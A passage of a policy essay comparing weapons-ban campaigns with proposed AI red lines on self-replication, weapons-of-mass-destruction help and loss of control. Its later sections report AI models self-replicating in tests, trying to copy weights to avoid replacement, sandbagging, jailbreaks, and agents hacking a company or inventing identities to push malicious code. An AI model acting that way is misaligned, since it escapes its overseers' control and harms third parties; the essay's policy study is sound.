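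The message was harder to transfer. Campaigners could explain in a few words that lasers blind soldiers and mines maim civilians. "Killer robots" is just as short, but it sounds like science fiction and lets opponents reply that the weapons do not exist yet. Because autonomy is a function and not a type of weapon, an autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely piloted one. It also causes no characteristic injury. The campaign's main legal argument was that machines could not tell civilians from combatants. This had worked against mines because they will never be able to make that distinction, but the argument would lose its force if software could.

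Horowitz and Macdonald (2017), in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, had reached a similar conclusion three years earlier. They saw the same network of organisations, use of the media and appeal to the law of war as in the mine campaign, but found three differences. Governments had agreed to ban mines before defining them, whereas autonomous weapons were such a broad category that states would almost certainly want a definition first. Autonomous weapons had caused no known casualties that campaigners could use to shock the public. And major armies had newer ways of doing what mines did, except possibly in Korea, while autonomous weapons could provide faster defences against missiles and keep working when radio links failed.

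Horowitz and Macdonald considered the third difference potentially the most important, and the European withdrawals from the mine treaty support their view. Rosert and Sauer focus more on how campaigners frame a weapon, including how the mine campaign played down the military value of mines. Good framing probably helped in the 1990s, when armies were already losing interest in mines, but it did not prevent Finland and Poland from later leaving the treaty.

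The forum was the other weak point. Rosert and Sauer cite a theory that new norms spread rapidly once about a third of all states, including influential ones, support them. In 2020 the campaign had the support of 30 states, and no government was leading it as Canada had led on mines or Norway on cluster munitions. They therefore advised against leaving the CCW at that point and proposed challenging its practice of deciding by consensus, which the convention does not strictly require. They also wanted campaigners to argue from human dignity instead of the weapons' inaccuracy, and to ask for a positive duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban.

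Some of this has since happened. Human control is now central to the GGE's text, and Human Rights Watch counts 76 states in favour of negotiations, more than a third of the UN's members. No treaty has followed, so either the number of supporters matters less than the theory suggests or the absence of influential states matters more.

Rosert and Sauer's central judgement, that a strategy copied from earlier campaigns was unlikely to produce a binding treaty in the CCW, has held up through November 2026. It is hard to say whether it held up for the reasons they gave, because American and Russian opposition could have blocked a better-designed campaign too. Both comparison cases were also successes, and without failed campaigns to compare them with, nobody can tell which conditions made the difference. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that their method cannot rank the conditions.

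In the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), the lawyer Natalie Nunn reads the same history more hopefully and takes a lesson from each protocol. The protocols on undetectable fragments and blinding lasers worked because they banned one precise feature early. The incendiary weapons protocol covers only weapons "primarily designed" to burn, which has led to long disputes about munitions that burn people as a side effect. The mines protocol came late and achieved too little. The protocol on explosive remnants shows that states can agree to record and clear what they leave behind even if they will not ban the weapon. Nunn therefore favours a two-tier treaty close to the campaign's version, with a duty to keep logs that investigators can use.

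This is sensible drafting advice, but it is a weaker explanation of why some bans succeeded. As Bruun noted, armies had little use for most of the weapons that the CCW bans outright. The AI researchers Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argue that banned weapons tend to be both inhumane and not very effective, and that autonomous weapons are not inherently inhumane or ineffective. They favour limits on autonomous weapons rather than a ban. Acting early may help, but the successful cases do not show that it is enough to secure a ban on a weapon that armies value.

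### Did failure in the CCW prepare a move elsewhere?

Some observers think deadlock in the CCW is useful. The political scientist Charli Carpenter argued this in *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, published in World Politics Review after the Review Conference of December 2021. In Carpenter's account, campaigners go to the CCW to find allies among the diplomats, hear the opposing arguments and build the relationships that a separate negotiation will need. They do not expect to convert the governments that can veto a treaty, but each veto makes the governments that use it look worse. Project Ploughshares similarly describes the CCW as "an incubator of sorts" and notes that all six treaties it reviewed followed weaker agreements.

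The campaigners had begun to argue this way themselves. In November 2022, Human Rights Watch urged governments to negotiate through the UN General Assembly or outside the UN, and Bonnie Docherty cited "ample precedent" for doing so (Common Dreams, 2022).

Support for a treaty grew during the years of deadlock, from 30 states in 2020 to 76, as one would expect from Carpenter's account. But Carpenter wrongly predicted that the next meeting about a treaty would take place outside Geneva. Governments were still drafting there in 2026, and the November conference told them to continue. The mine and cluster munitions campaigns each moved elsewhere after one failed Review Conference, while the autonomous weapons campaign has now been through three that did not produce a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

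Carpenter did identify what was missing, a government willing to host and pay for a separate process. Without one, failure in the CCW does not lead to a treaty elsewhere. Remembering only the failures that led to treaties also risks making the strategy look more reliable than it is. After states failed to deal with explosive weapons in populated areas at the 2016 Review Conference, they took the subject outside the CCW, but they set out to write a political declaration rather than a treaty.

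### Stuart Russell's account and the "early test"

Stuart Russell, who later helped start the dialogues behind the Beijing statement, gives an insider's account of the campaign in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Human Rights Watch wrote to him in February 2013, asking for support and warning that robots might shoot children playing with toy guns. Russell came to see this emphasis on accidents as a strategic mistake because it distracted from how the weapons would change warfare and the balance of power.

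At the CCW in 2015 Russell appealed to national self-interest instead. He argued that a weapon that needs no operator can be very small and cheap, that a shipping container might hold a million of them, and that one person could launch them all. They would be weapons of mass destruction that almost anyone could afford. The United States had accepted similar reasoning in 1969, when President Nixon renounced biological weapons after concluding that they would reduce American security. But while the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked Russell's argument, the Americans and British disliked it, and Russell suspects they wanted to keep their military lead.

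In 2017 Russell helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny killer drones, and showed it at the CCW. The Russian ambassador objected that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Earlier that year, a Turkish manufacturer had revealed an armed drone called the Kargu. A UN report later described its use in Libya in 2020 to hunt retreating fighters.

In 2019 the physicist Max Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to Boston, where they considered a compromise that would ban only small anti-personnel weapons, by setting a minimum weight and explosive payload. The precedent was the 1868 ban on exploding projectiles below 400 grams. Major powers could keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft, but nobody could build swarms of small weapons. Russell thought this better than nothing but far from ideal, since it would in effect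 accept that machines may decide whom to kill.

The Future of Life Institute, which funded the film, had a further reason for wanting a treaty. Aguirre (2020), in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, presented autonomous weapons as a rehearsal for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better. Aguirre saw the same problems in both: rivals have reasons to race, militaries are likely to be involved, and people may be unable to predict or control what they have built. In both, the danger comes first from the systems' incompetence and later from their competence. Aguirre argued that the institutions to manage AGI would not appear without earlier groundwork, and that autonomous weapons offered the easiest chance of a "win" among military powers, because they were unpopular and few strong interest groups were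 pushing for them.

One reader replied that defence companies and national security officials would supply that push, and that agreement on civilian AI would surely be easier. The lack of an autonomous weapons treaty by 2026 is a very bad sign for AI red lines if autonomous weapons were the easy case. It is a weaker sign if they were a hard case because armies wanted them, and a red line against something that few governments want might then do better. The second reading fits the history of earlier bans better, though it is encouraging for only some of the red lines.

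### The same conditions applied to AI red lines

The table compares three proposed AI red lines with three of the weapons. An asterisk marks an inference. Every entry for the red lines is an inference, since none of these studies examined them.

| | Visible victims | Clearly bounded object | Military or commercial value | Substitutes | Actors able to cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Very few, but blindness was familiar | Yes, lasers designed to blind | Limited | Dazzlers and other lasers | Militaries in about 30 countries had an interest in lasers |
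| Anti-personnel mines | Many | Yes | Low for major armies by the 1990s | Newer military technologies | Most armies and many armed groups* |
| Autonomous weapons | None known in 2017, and hard to identify since* | No, a function of many weapons | High | Remotely operated weapons, if links hold* | More than a dozen states were developing them in 2022 |
| AI self-replication | No characteristic victim* | Fairly clear, if "authorisation" is clear* | Low for unauthorised copying, high for AI that manages computers* | Copying with human approval* | Few developers at first, many users if they release capable models* |
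| AI help with weapons of mass destruction | Many from the weapons, but AI's part would be hard to show* | The weapons are, but much of the knowledge has peaceful uses* | Low for the weapons help, high for the underlying science* | Models that withhold dangerous help* | Developers, and anyone who can misuse a model* |
| Loss of control | None in advance* | No, an outcome with many possible causes* | None in the outcome, high in the autonomy that could lead to it* | Closer human supervision, at a cost in speed* | Few developers at first, more as costs fall* |

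Self-replication looks most like the blinding laser, because a company can give it up and still copy its models whenever a person approves. Loss of control is closer to autonomous weapons, because developers profit from the independence that makes it possible and would dispute when that independence becomes dangerous.

A campaign for a ban can succeed without current victims to show. The ICRC had almost no laser casualties to show in 1994, so it put a picture of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War on the cover of its brochure. Campaigners against AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction could likewise borrow images, for instance from earlier chemical attacks. It is hard to think of an equivalent image for an AI system that nobody can shut down, and using robots from films would bring back the science-fiction problem.

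Copying the laser protocol's wording would be a mistake, however. It prohibits weapons designed to blind and exempts accidental blinding, which was tolerable because accidents with laser range-finders are limited. An AI system might copy itself even though nobody designed it to, which is much of what worries the scientists behind the red lines. A ban on systems "specifically designed" to self-replicate would miss this case. Negotiators would have to ban any system able to self-replicate, and developers would then have to test for that ability.

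The Ottawa model has a different weakness when applied to AI. Countries that join a mine treaty can clear their fields and protect their people even without Russia or China. An AI treaty without the United States or China would leave out the leading developers, and a system that escaped from one of their laboratories could run on computers in the countries that had signed.

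## What the proposed AI red lines would prohibit

How much an AI red line would resemble the laser or mine bans depends on its wording, and the wording proposed so far is very brief. The Global Call for AI Red Lines describes most of its examples in a single sentence each. IDAIS's 2024 Beijing statement describes each of its five lines in one or two sentences.

| Red line | Global Call | IDAIS, Beijing statement |
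|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | No developing or deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization" | No AI that can "copy or improve itself" unless people explicitly approve and assist |
| Weapons of mass destruction | No deploying AI systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction" or violate the biological and chemical weapons conventions | No AI that would "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design such weapons, or that violates the same conventions |
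| Loss of control | No developing AI systems that people could not shut down at once after losing "meaningful human control" | No line under this name, but bans on AI that acts to "unduly increase its power and influence" and on AI that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about the other lines |

These sentences describe AI systems, but a treaty can only bind states and, through them, companies and individuals. The Global Call's organisers expect governments to write a treaty into national law, license advanced systems, order audits and penalise violations. Developers would therefore carry most of the duties, and each line's wording determines when those duties begin. The self-replication line covers development, so a company would breach it by training a model capable of copying itself, even before anyone else could use the model. The weapons line covers only deployment,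 so a company could apparently keep a dangerous model for its own research.

These red lines hardly mention users. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, separates lines on uses, which restrict the people who deploy or operate AI, from lines on behaviours, which restrict how developers design it. A system must refuse to cross a behaviour line even if its user orders it to. All three lines in the table concern behaviour, whereas the Global Call lists autonomous weapons among the uses.

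### Self-replication

A red line on self-replication would have to prohibit only unauthorised copying, because companies routinely run many copies of the same model and use automated tools to start and stop them as demand changes. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report, defines self-replication as an AI agent deploying a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

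The phrase "other machines" addresses an early objection. A commenter on the launch post of the Global Call for AI Red Lines pointed out that evolutionary algorithms, which copy and vary candidate solutions inside a program, also replicate and are harmless. Another commenter replied that these algorithms are nothing like software that spreads across the internet.

Authorisation is harder to define. In one of the technical report's test scenarios, an agent has to balance a service's workload across several machines. If it copies itself to do so, its operator has approved the goal but perhaps not the copies. Delegates to the GGE similarly disagreed about how much a person must decide for the choice of target to count as human rather than the weapon's.

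Evaluators can test for the ability to self-replicate before any system uses it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that measure separate skills an escaping system would need, such as obtaining money and computing power. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of these evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models exceeded 60 per cent. They did best at the early stages of self-replication and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing.

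In May 2026 Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published a test of the whole sequence. They told models to break into a deliberately insecure test machine and set up a working copy there. The results exclude runs in which a model refused:

| Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, which anyone can download | 19% |
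| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights and were copying a Qwen model, so strictly speaking they did not replicate themselves. The Qwen models did replicate themselves, and in one demonstration a single instruction produced a chain of three successive copies on servers in different countries, with no further human help.

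*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) gives the evidence on replication its lowest grade, "speculative", because the two studies it reviews had conflicting results. But it covers only systems available up to mid-2025, before most of this improvement.

Someone has probably already crossed the red line on self-replication if it concerns ability, as both texts suggest, because some public models can copy themselves onto a weakly defended server when told to. These tests do not show a breach if that requires an unauthorised copy outside a laboratory. AISI had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, although Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights after learning that they would be replaced.

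A ban on the ability to replicate autonomously would require developers to withdraw capable models or remove skills that customers pay for, such as managing servers, and nobody could recall the weights that people have already downloaded. Companies have instead relaxed their own policies on this ability. Anthropic's safety policy originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the company removed that trigger in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay releases.

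Both texts also include self-improvement in the same red line, which makes it much harder to apply. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a London workshop of 76 experts in December 2025, where participants noted that companies already use AI to train and improve AI, so any limit would look arbitrary. The Beijing wording would allow this with human approval and assistance, but a person could comply while approving every change without understanding it, which would defeat the purpose of the rule. A separate demand in 2026 covered only recursive self-improvement.

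### Help with weapons of mass destruction

Treaties already outlaw biological and chemical weapons, so campaigners do not have to persuade governments that the harm is unacceptable. They still need to explain what "facilitate" means, since a chemistry textbook facilitates weapons development to some degree. The Beijing statement's phrase "substantially increase" sets a higher threshold, but the statement does not define "substantially".

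The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, to which Stuart Russell contributed, acknowledges that this line is hard to define because the effect of advice depends on the user's intentions and prior knowledge. The same answer might be useless to a novice and unnecessary for an expert, but decisive for someone in between. Some participants in The Future Society's workshop wanted to forbid any response that could assist a weapons maker, including molecular structures and protein sequences. Applied broadly, that rule would also hinder much medical research.

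Under the Global Call's wording, deploying the system is the breach, so the evidence has to come from tests before release. One kind of test compares models with experts. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in each of biology and chemistry. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. By 2025 the best models scored up to 60 per cent higher than these experts.

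An uplift study is more informative because it compares people who have an AI system with people who do not. AISI asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols for a virology task. Those using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet. A written protocol is still far from a weapon, which also requires materials and practical skill. However, in other AISI studies, novices completed difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help.

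Developers run their own tests and publish the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological risk, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones that would normally require very rare expertise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 treats the underlying model as having CB-1 capabilities and places it below CB-2. Anthropic called the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models and thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also placed the later Claude Opus 5 at CB-1.

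Anthropic again concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2. In an outside review, MCNAIR pointed out how much that conclusion depended on evaluations run by people. Such evaluations are probably the most realistic available, but they are slow and would be hard for an international inspector to repeat for every new model.

If the Global Call is read literally, companies have probably crossed this line already. Anthropic would presumably reply that regulators should judge its deployed product as a whole, including the filters that block dangerous requests. This is reasonable, but it turns the line into a standard for safeguards, and no existing safeguard is fully effective. AISI found universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's refusals across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. Finding one took 10 minutes of expert time for one model and more than seven hours for another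 released six months later.

Regulators could set a minimum effort that an attacker must need to bypass a model's safeguards, and prohibit models that fall below it. Closed models might pass, but models with downloadable weights would mostly fail, since users can remove their refusals with little effort. Regulators would also have to choose the baseline for measuring uplift. If they compared each new model with what people can already do with older ones, every release might add only a little, and none would cross the red line.

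A March 2026 report by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons begins a list of ways people could misuse AI to make chemical weapons. The Global Call cites the report as a possible basis for a more precise red line.

### Loss of control

The Global Call's third line requires an off switch that works when people have lost control, which is when a system might resist being shut down. Developers can easily demonstrate a switch on a cooperative system, but doing so on an uncooperative one is much harder because they would first have to build or simulate such a system.

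The Beijing statement instead forbids power seeking and deception. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* suggests defining power seeking as an action that gives the system "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". An agent that rents a faster server to finish its work would meet that definition, and according to the post, it is difficult to separate harmless cases from dangerous ones. The ban on deception may matter more, because all the other red lines rely on tests that a deceptive model could pass. AISI has confirmed that some models can deliberately underperform in tests when told to.

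Researchers define loss of control in different ways. Uuk and colleagues define it as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system. They also describe other researchers' scale, which runs from "deviation", which does little harm and is easy to stop, through "bounded" loss of control, which is severe but stoppable, to "strict" loss of control, which is severe and hard to stop. The Global Call's red line is aimed at strict loss of control, and a penalty imposed after it occurred would come too late.

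The evidence available beforehand is weak. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade that reflects the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability. None of the studies gave strong reason to think that laboratory results carry over to real use. Such evidence may be impossible to get for the most dangerous properties, because no responsible researcher would release a dangerous system to see what it does.

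In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that AI systems did not consistently show the relevant capabilities in deployment and could not yet combine them well enough to escape control. Two incidents in July made that conclusion look less secure. Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, described the agents as having escaped OpenAI's control.

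AISI's *Incident Report* describes the other incident. AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code, although nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, so the conditions were unlike ordinary use.

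These agents did things their operators had neither predicted nor wanted, which fits Uuk and colleagues' definition fairly well. However, the AISI runs probably did not cross the Global Call's line, because staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The behaviour had begun three days earlier. Staff cannot respond to behaviour they have not noticed, so a workable line would need a time limit for detection as well as for shutdown.

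The AISI incident also shows how hard it could be to assign responsibility. Anthropic developed the model, but a government institute chose the settings. Anthropic would be to blame under a red line on development, but a red line on use would put the blame on the testers, whose work the red lines depend on. In the system card for its next models, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents.

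Some participants in The Future Society's workshop proposed more concrete rules that would forbid models to update their own weights while running, to control the hardware that hosts them, or to use large financial and cloud computing services. Inspectors could check permissions like these far more easily than a model's intentions. The rules resemble the limits on area and duration in the regulated tier for weapons, and they have a similar drawback, because much of an agent's commercial value comes from using financial and cloud services. Participants also warned that a capable model might get around the rules by persuading people to act for it.

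### What could replace the test from the law of war

Governments already accept a test from international humanitarian law that can be applied to autonomous weapons, which is whether an army could use the weapon lawfully in any setting. The same test would prohibit almost no general-purpose AI, because models with dangerous capabilities also have lawful uses. A model that could help somebody design a pathogen can also help design a vaccine, and a model able to copy itself onto a server can also summarise documents.

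Each AI line would therefore need a question of its own. The closest equivalents are probably these:

- **Self-replication:** With the access it will have in use, could the system set up a working copy on a machine that its operator has not approved?
- **Weapons of mass destruction:** After a set amount of effort to defeat its safeguards, would the system take people substantially closer to a weapon than they could otherwise get?
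- **Loss of control:** Could its operators detect a problem and stop every copy within a set time, even if the system worked against them?

The answers depend on the model, its safeguards and its permissions, and could change with a software update. They therefore depend on the setting as much as the results of the weapons campaigners' test of meaningful human control do.

Red lines would be easier to enforce if they were clear, obviously necessary and the same everywhere, which are the properties the World Economic Forum lists for a good line. The three lines meet these criteria to different degrees. An inspector could recognise an unauthorised copy of an AI system, but many people would not see why copying is terrible in itself. Experts would argue about what counts as helping to build a biological weapon, although everyone can see why such help is terrible.

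*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* describes a method for narrowing such arguments. Regulators would define what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable, then use case studies to shrink the grey area. Norway did the same for weapons with its examples of the licence plate and the tank convoy.

Someone must also decide who has to prove compliance, and to what standard. IDAIS puts the burden on developers, who could offer "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs", which are very different standards. The OECD post argues that developers of current language models probably could not show with high confidence that their systems will stay within the lines, and that they should then change how they build AI. It compares them to nuclear plant operators, who must prove a plant is safe before switching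 it on.

This is consistent, but it would prohibit most of today's leading models, and the governments that host their developers are very unlikely to accept that. If evaluations alone were enough, the models could remain legal, but the red line would be only as reliable as the tests. The IHL-only approach to weapons prohibits very little, so it avoids this choice.

### The objection that the Global Call names no lines

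Soon after the launch, critics complained that the Global Call called for red lines without specifying any. One critic argued that its definition of a red line would allow three deliberately bad examples: bans on AI that threatens many jobs, communicates inaccurate things or takes water from communities short of it. Signatories might therefore believe they had endorsed very different policies, the critic argued. The critic also objected that a red line should be a recognisable threshold, but most of the organisers' examples describe abilities that improve gradually.

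The organisers replied that governments, advised by scientists, should make the choice. The Global Call for AI Red Lines had stated from the beginning that it does not endorse specific lines and that they must be defined through "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". One organiser added that putting a specific line in the text would probably have killed the project. Even the core team was unsure of the wording, the organiser said, and thought some versions would do harm. The same organiser argued that thresholds can be useful even if they are arbitrary. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants choose a maximum probability of disaster, and a technical body could set and update equivalent figures for AI.

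As the reply shows, vagueness helped the organisers win so many signatures, and it helped the GGE in the same way. But governments argued for years over definitions even when considering the weapons campaign's much simpler demand, and the Global Call gave them 15 months to choose the red lines, define them and make them enforceable.

The organisers have since held six workshops and expanded some of their examples. The example on cyberattacks now specifies several kinds of attack. The wording on self-replication, weapons of mass destruction and termination has not changed since the launch.

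### Prohibitions that end when conditions are met

A government might refuse to permanently ban a technology that could become safe, but accept a conditional prohibition that lasts until someone shows the technology meets certain safety criteria.

AI companies already have rules of roughly this kind. One that the Global Call cites as an early red line is OpenAI's commitment to halt further development of models with critical cyber capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI defines the critical level fairly precisely. Under one of its two criteria, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention. GPT-6 Astra reached it in September 2026, and OpenAI released the model with stronger protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). OpenAI both set the condition and decided that it had met it, whereas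 governments would want somebody else to make that decision.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes an agreement between NATO members and China that caps the computing power used to train an AI model, and considers what should allow the cap to rise. Finke surveyed earlier treaties on arms and the environment and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether. Their provisions for ending commitments mostly cover how a state may leave early.

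Finke judges possible conditions by four qualities, in order of importance: whether they track the real risk, whether they leave states enough sovereignty, whether states can verify them, and whether they have precedents. The most accurate conditions are not the easiest to verify:

- **A fixed time limit** is simple to verify and has many precedents, but the date says nothing about whether AI has become safe. Companies could also spend the time preparing to race when the limit expires.
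- **Progress in preparedness**, such as better safety research and stronger public defences, tracks the risk most closely. Experts would have to judge it, and governments might disagree with them.
- **An absence of AI incidents** is easy to check, but systems that are safe under the cap might not be safe above it. Anyone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an incident.

Finke recommends restrictions that would apply immediately and last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. After extraordinary events, a state could leave on four months' notice. That period is based on the fastest known construction of a large AI data centre, and would give members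 time to respond if an outsider started to catch up.

Finke's plan is weakest after five years, when a government that wanted the cap to end could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. A single objector might therefore be able to end an existing rule, whereas in the CCW it can block a new one. Finke suggests that agreement from a chosen subset of members could be enough, which would reduce the problem if the leading AI states accepted it.

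A cap on computing power needs a provision for lifting it, because computing power is only a proxy for danger and the cap restricts harmless models along with dangerous ones. Finke thinks a ban on a dangerous capability, such as autonomous self-replication, might not need such a provision, since the ban would address the risk directly. But nobody has yet defined such capabilities in a way that would withstand determined attempts at evasion, so Finke prefers the cap for now.

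Some of the three red lines suit a conditional prohibition better than others. The ban on AI helping terrorists build biological weapons can be permanent, because no government is likely to want it lifted, although the safeguards it requires will change. The red line on self-replication is already conditional, because it allows replication that humans have authorised. The red line on loss of control suits the conditional form best, because states could forbid systems above a set capability level until developers showed that operators could reliably stop them. States would still need a shutdown test that they all trusted.

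## The legal basis for weapons bans and for AI red lines

Governments already accept that the law limits how armies may fight, so the dispute over autonomous weapons is about what the existing rules imply for a new kind of weapon. Campaigners for AI red lines can also build on existing law when the red line concerns weapons of mass destruction, but they have much less law to build on for self-replication and loss of control.

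### How lawyers get from the law of war to a ban

Two rules of IHL can make a weapon unlawful wherever an army uses it. One forbids weapons that cause suffering with no military purpose, such as munitions whose fragments do not show up on X-rays. The other forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature because nobody can aim them at a specific military target or limit their effects as the law requires. A contagious germ is the clearest example, since it infects anyone it reaches.

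The rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to attacks rather than weapons. An army that fires an accurate missile at a crowded market breaks the law, but the missile remains legal. To justify banning a weapon on the basis of these rules, campaigners have to argue that its users would break them so often that only a complete ban could protect civilians. This was much of the case against anti-personnel mines. An army could lay mines lawfully in a fenced and guarded field, but in practice mines went on maiming farmers for decades. The ICRC makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons that target people. Such an argument depends partly on a prediction about behaviour, and a government that trusts its own forces can always reply that the prediction does not apply to them.

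Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons against these rules before using them. From the first studies of a weapon onward, a state must determine whether the law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". The article covers any means or method of warfare, so a military would have to review a program that spreads through enemy computers as well as a drone. However, each government reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the results. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol, reviewers need to consider a weapon's expected use but do not have to foresee every misuse. A similar review for AI would have to go further, because the red lines mostly concern misuse and unexpected behaviour.

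Campaigners also rely on the Martens clause, which the Russian lawyer Fyodor Martens proposed at the Hague peace conference of 1899. In its modern wording, the clause keeps people in war under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" even where no treaty applies. Human Rights Watch argued in 2018 that autonomous weapons conflict with both, since a machine has no compassion and much of the public finds the idea repugnant.

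In 1996, the International Court of Justice applied such principles to nuclear weapons, after the UN General Assembly asked whether international law ever permits their use. The court affirmed that the principle of distinction and the ban on unnecessary suffering bind every state, and it called the Martens clause an effective answer to rapid changes in military technology. It found that using nuclear weapons would generally violate IHL. But it could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them in extreme self-defence, with its survival at stake, and the judges split seven to seven before the president's casting vote. Since these principles did not clearly outlaw nuclear weapons, they are very unlikely to outlaw autonomous weapons without a treaty.

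### How existing law helped the weapons campaign, and how it hindered

The law gave delegates a common vocabulary. When Norway and China disagreed about which weapons count as autonomous, they could still discuss particular attacks in terms that every military lawyer understands. The law also gave them an institution, the CCW, which exists to turn the general principles of IHL into rules for particular weapons. The GGE did not have to establish that indiscriminate weapons are wrong. The organisers of the Global Call have no equivalent forum, and they have to argue about whether a harm exists while also arguing about how to prevent it.

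But opponents of a treaty can use the same law. They point out that IHL applies to every weapon, including those invented after the rules were written. A weapon that cannot comply is therefore already illegal, weapons reviews should identify it, and commanders remain responsible for whatever they launch. On this view, a new treaty would either repeat these rules needlessly or prohibit weapons that an army could use lawfully, which might lead to more deaths among soldiers and civilians. The United States has long preferred statements about how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, and Russia sees no convincing case for anything more.

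The argument is sound but incomplete, and campaigners weaken their case when they suggest that no law governs autonomous weapons. The main disagreement is about an assumption behind the rules. The drafters took for granted that a person would judge each attack at roughly the time it happened, which is probably why they never wrote it down as a requirement. Supporters of a treaty think the rules make little sense without that person, while opponents regard the person as a feature of older technology that the law happened to describe. Reading the 1977 text more closely cannot settle this, so a new agreement would be useful even to a government that already obeys the old one.

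Past weapons bans also suggest that general rules are not enough. States wrote a separate protocol on blinding lasers even though they had already prohibited unnecessary suffering, and they banned mines even though they had already prohibited indiscriminate attacks.

Another drawback of relying on IHL was that it narrowed the subject. According to an article in War on the Rocks, efforts to govern military AI concentrate on military operations and IHL, and leave critical gaps in the protection of civilians. IHL applies only in armed conflict, so it does not cover a police force that uses an armed drone on protesters.

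### Treaties that already cover weapons of mass destruction

Of the three red lines, the one on weapons of mass destruction has the firmest legal basis. Three treaties and a UN Security Council resolution already prohibit most of what it is meant to prevent, and most of these instruments specify how governments must deal with private individuals and companies.

| Instrument | What it forbids states to do | What states must do about private actors |
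|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification | Prohibit and prevent the same acts on their territory and anywhere under their control |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Develop, make, hold or use chemical weapons, or help anyone else to do so | Forbid people and companies to do what the state itself may not do, with criminal penalties that also cover citizens abroad |
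| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Nuclear-armed members may not hand over nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to make them. Other members may not make or acquire them. | No express duty to pass criminal laws, but members without nuclear weapons must accept inspection of all peaceful nuclear material on their territory, whoever owns it |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) | Support private groups that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Outlaw such attempts, including assisting or financing them, and control the related materials, equipment and technology |

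Resolution 1540 is the broadest, because the Security Council adopted it under the part of the UN Charter that binds every member state. It applies even to India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Suppose a company releases a capable AI model and a stranger uses it to plan the production of a nerve agent. The stranger has committed a crime in any country that has carried out its treaty duties. The company probably has not, because assisting a crime usually requires knowing about it, and the company sold a general-purpose product to millions of customers. Its government has not clearly broken a treaty either, since it did outlaw chemical weapons. These rules therefore apply much more easily to the person who makes the weapon than to the developer whose model was used.

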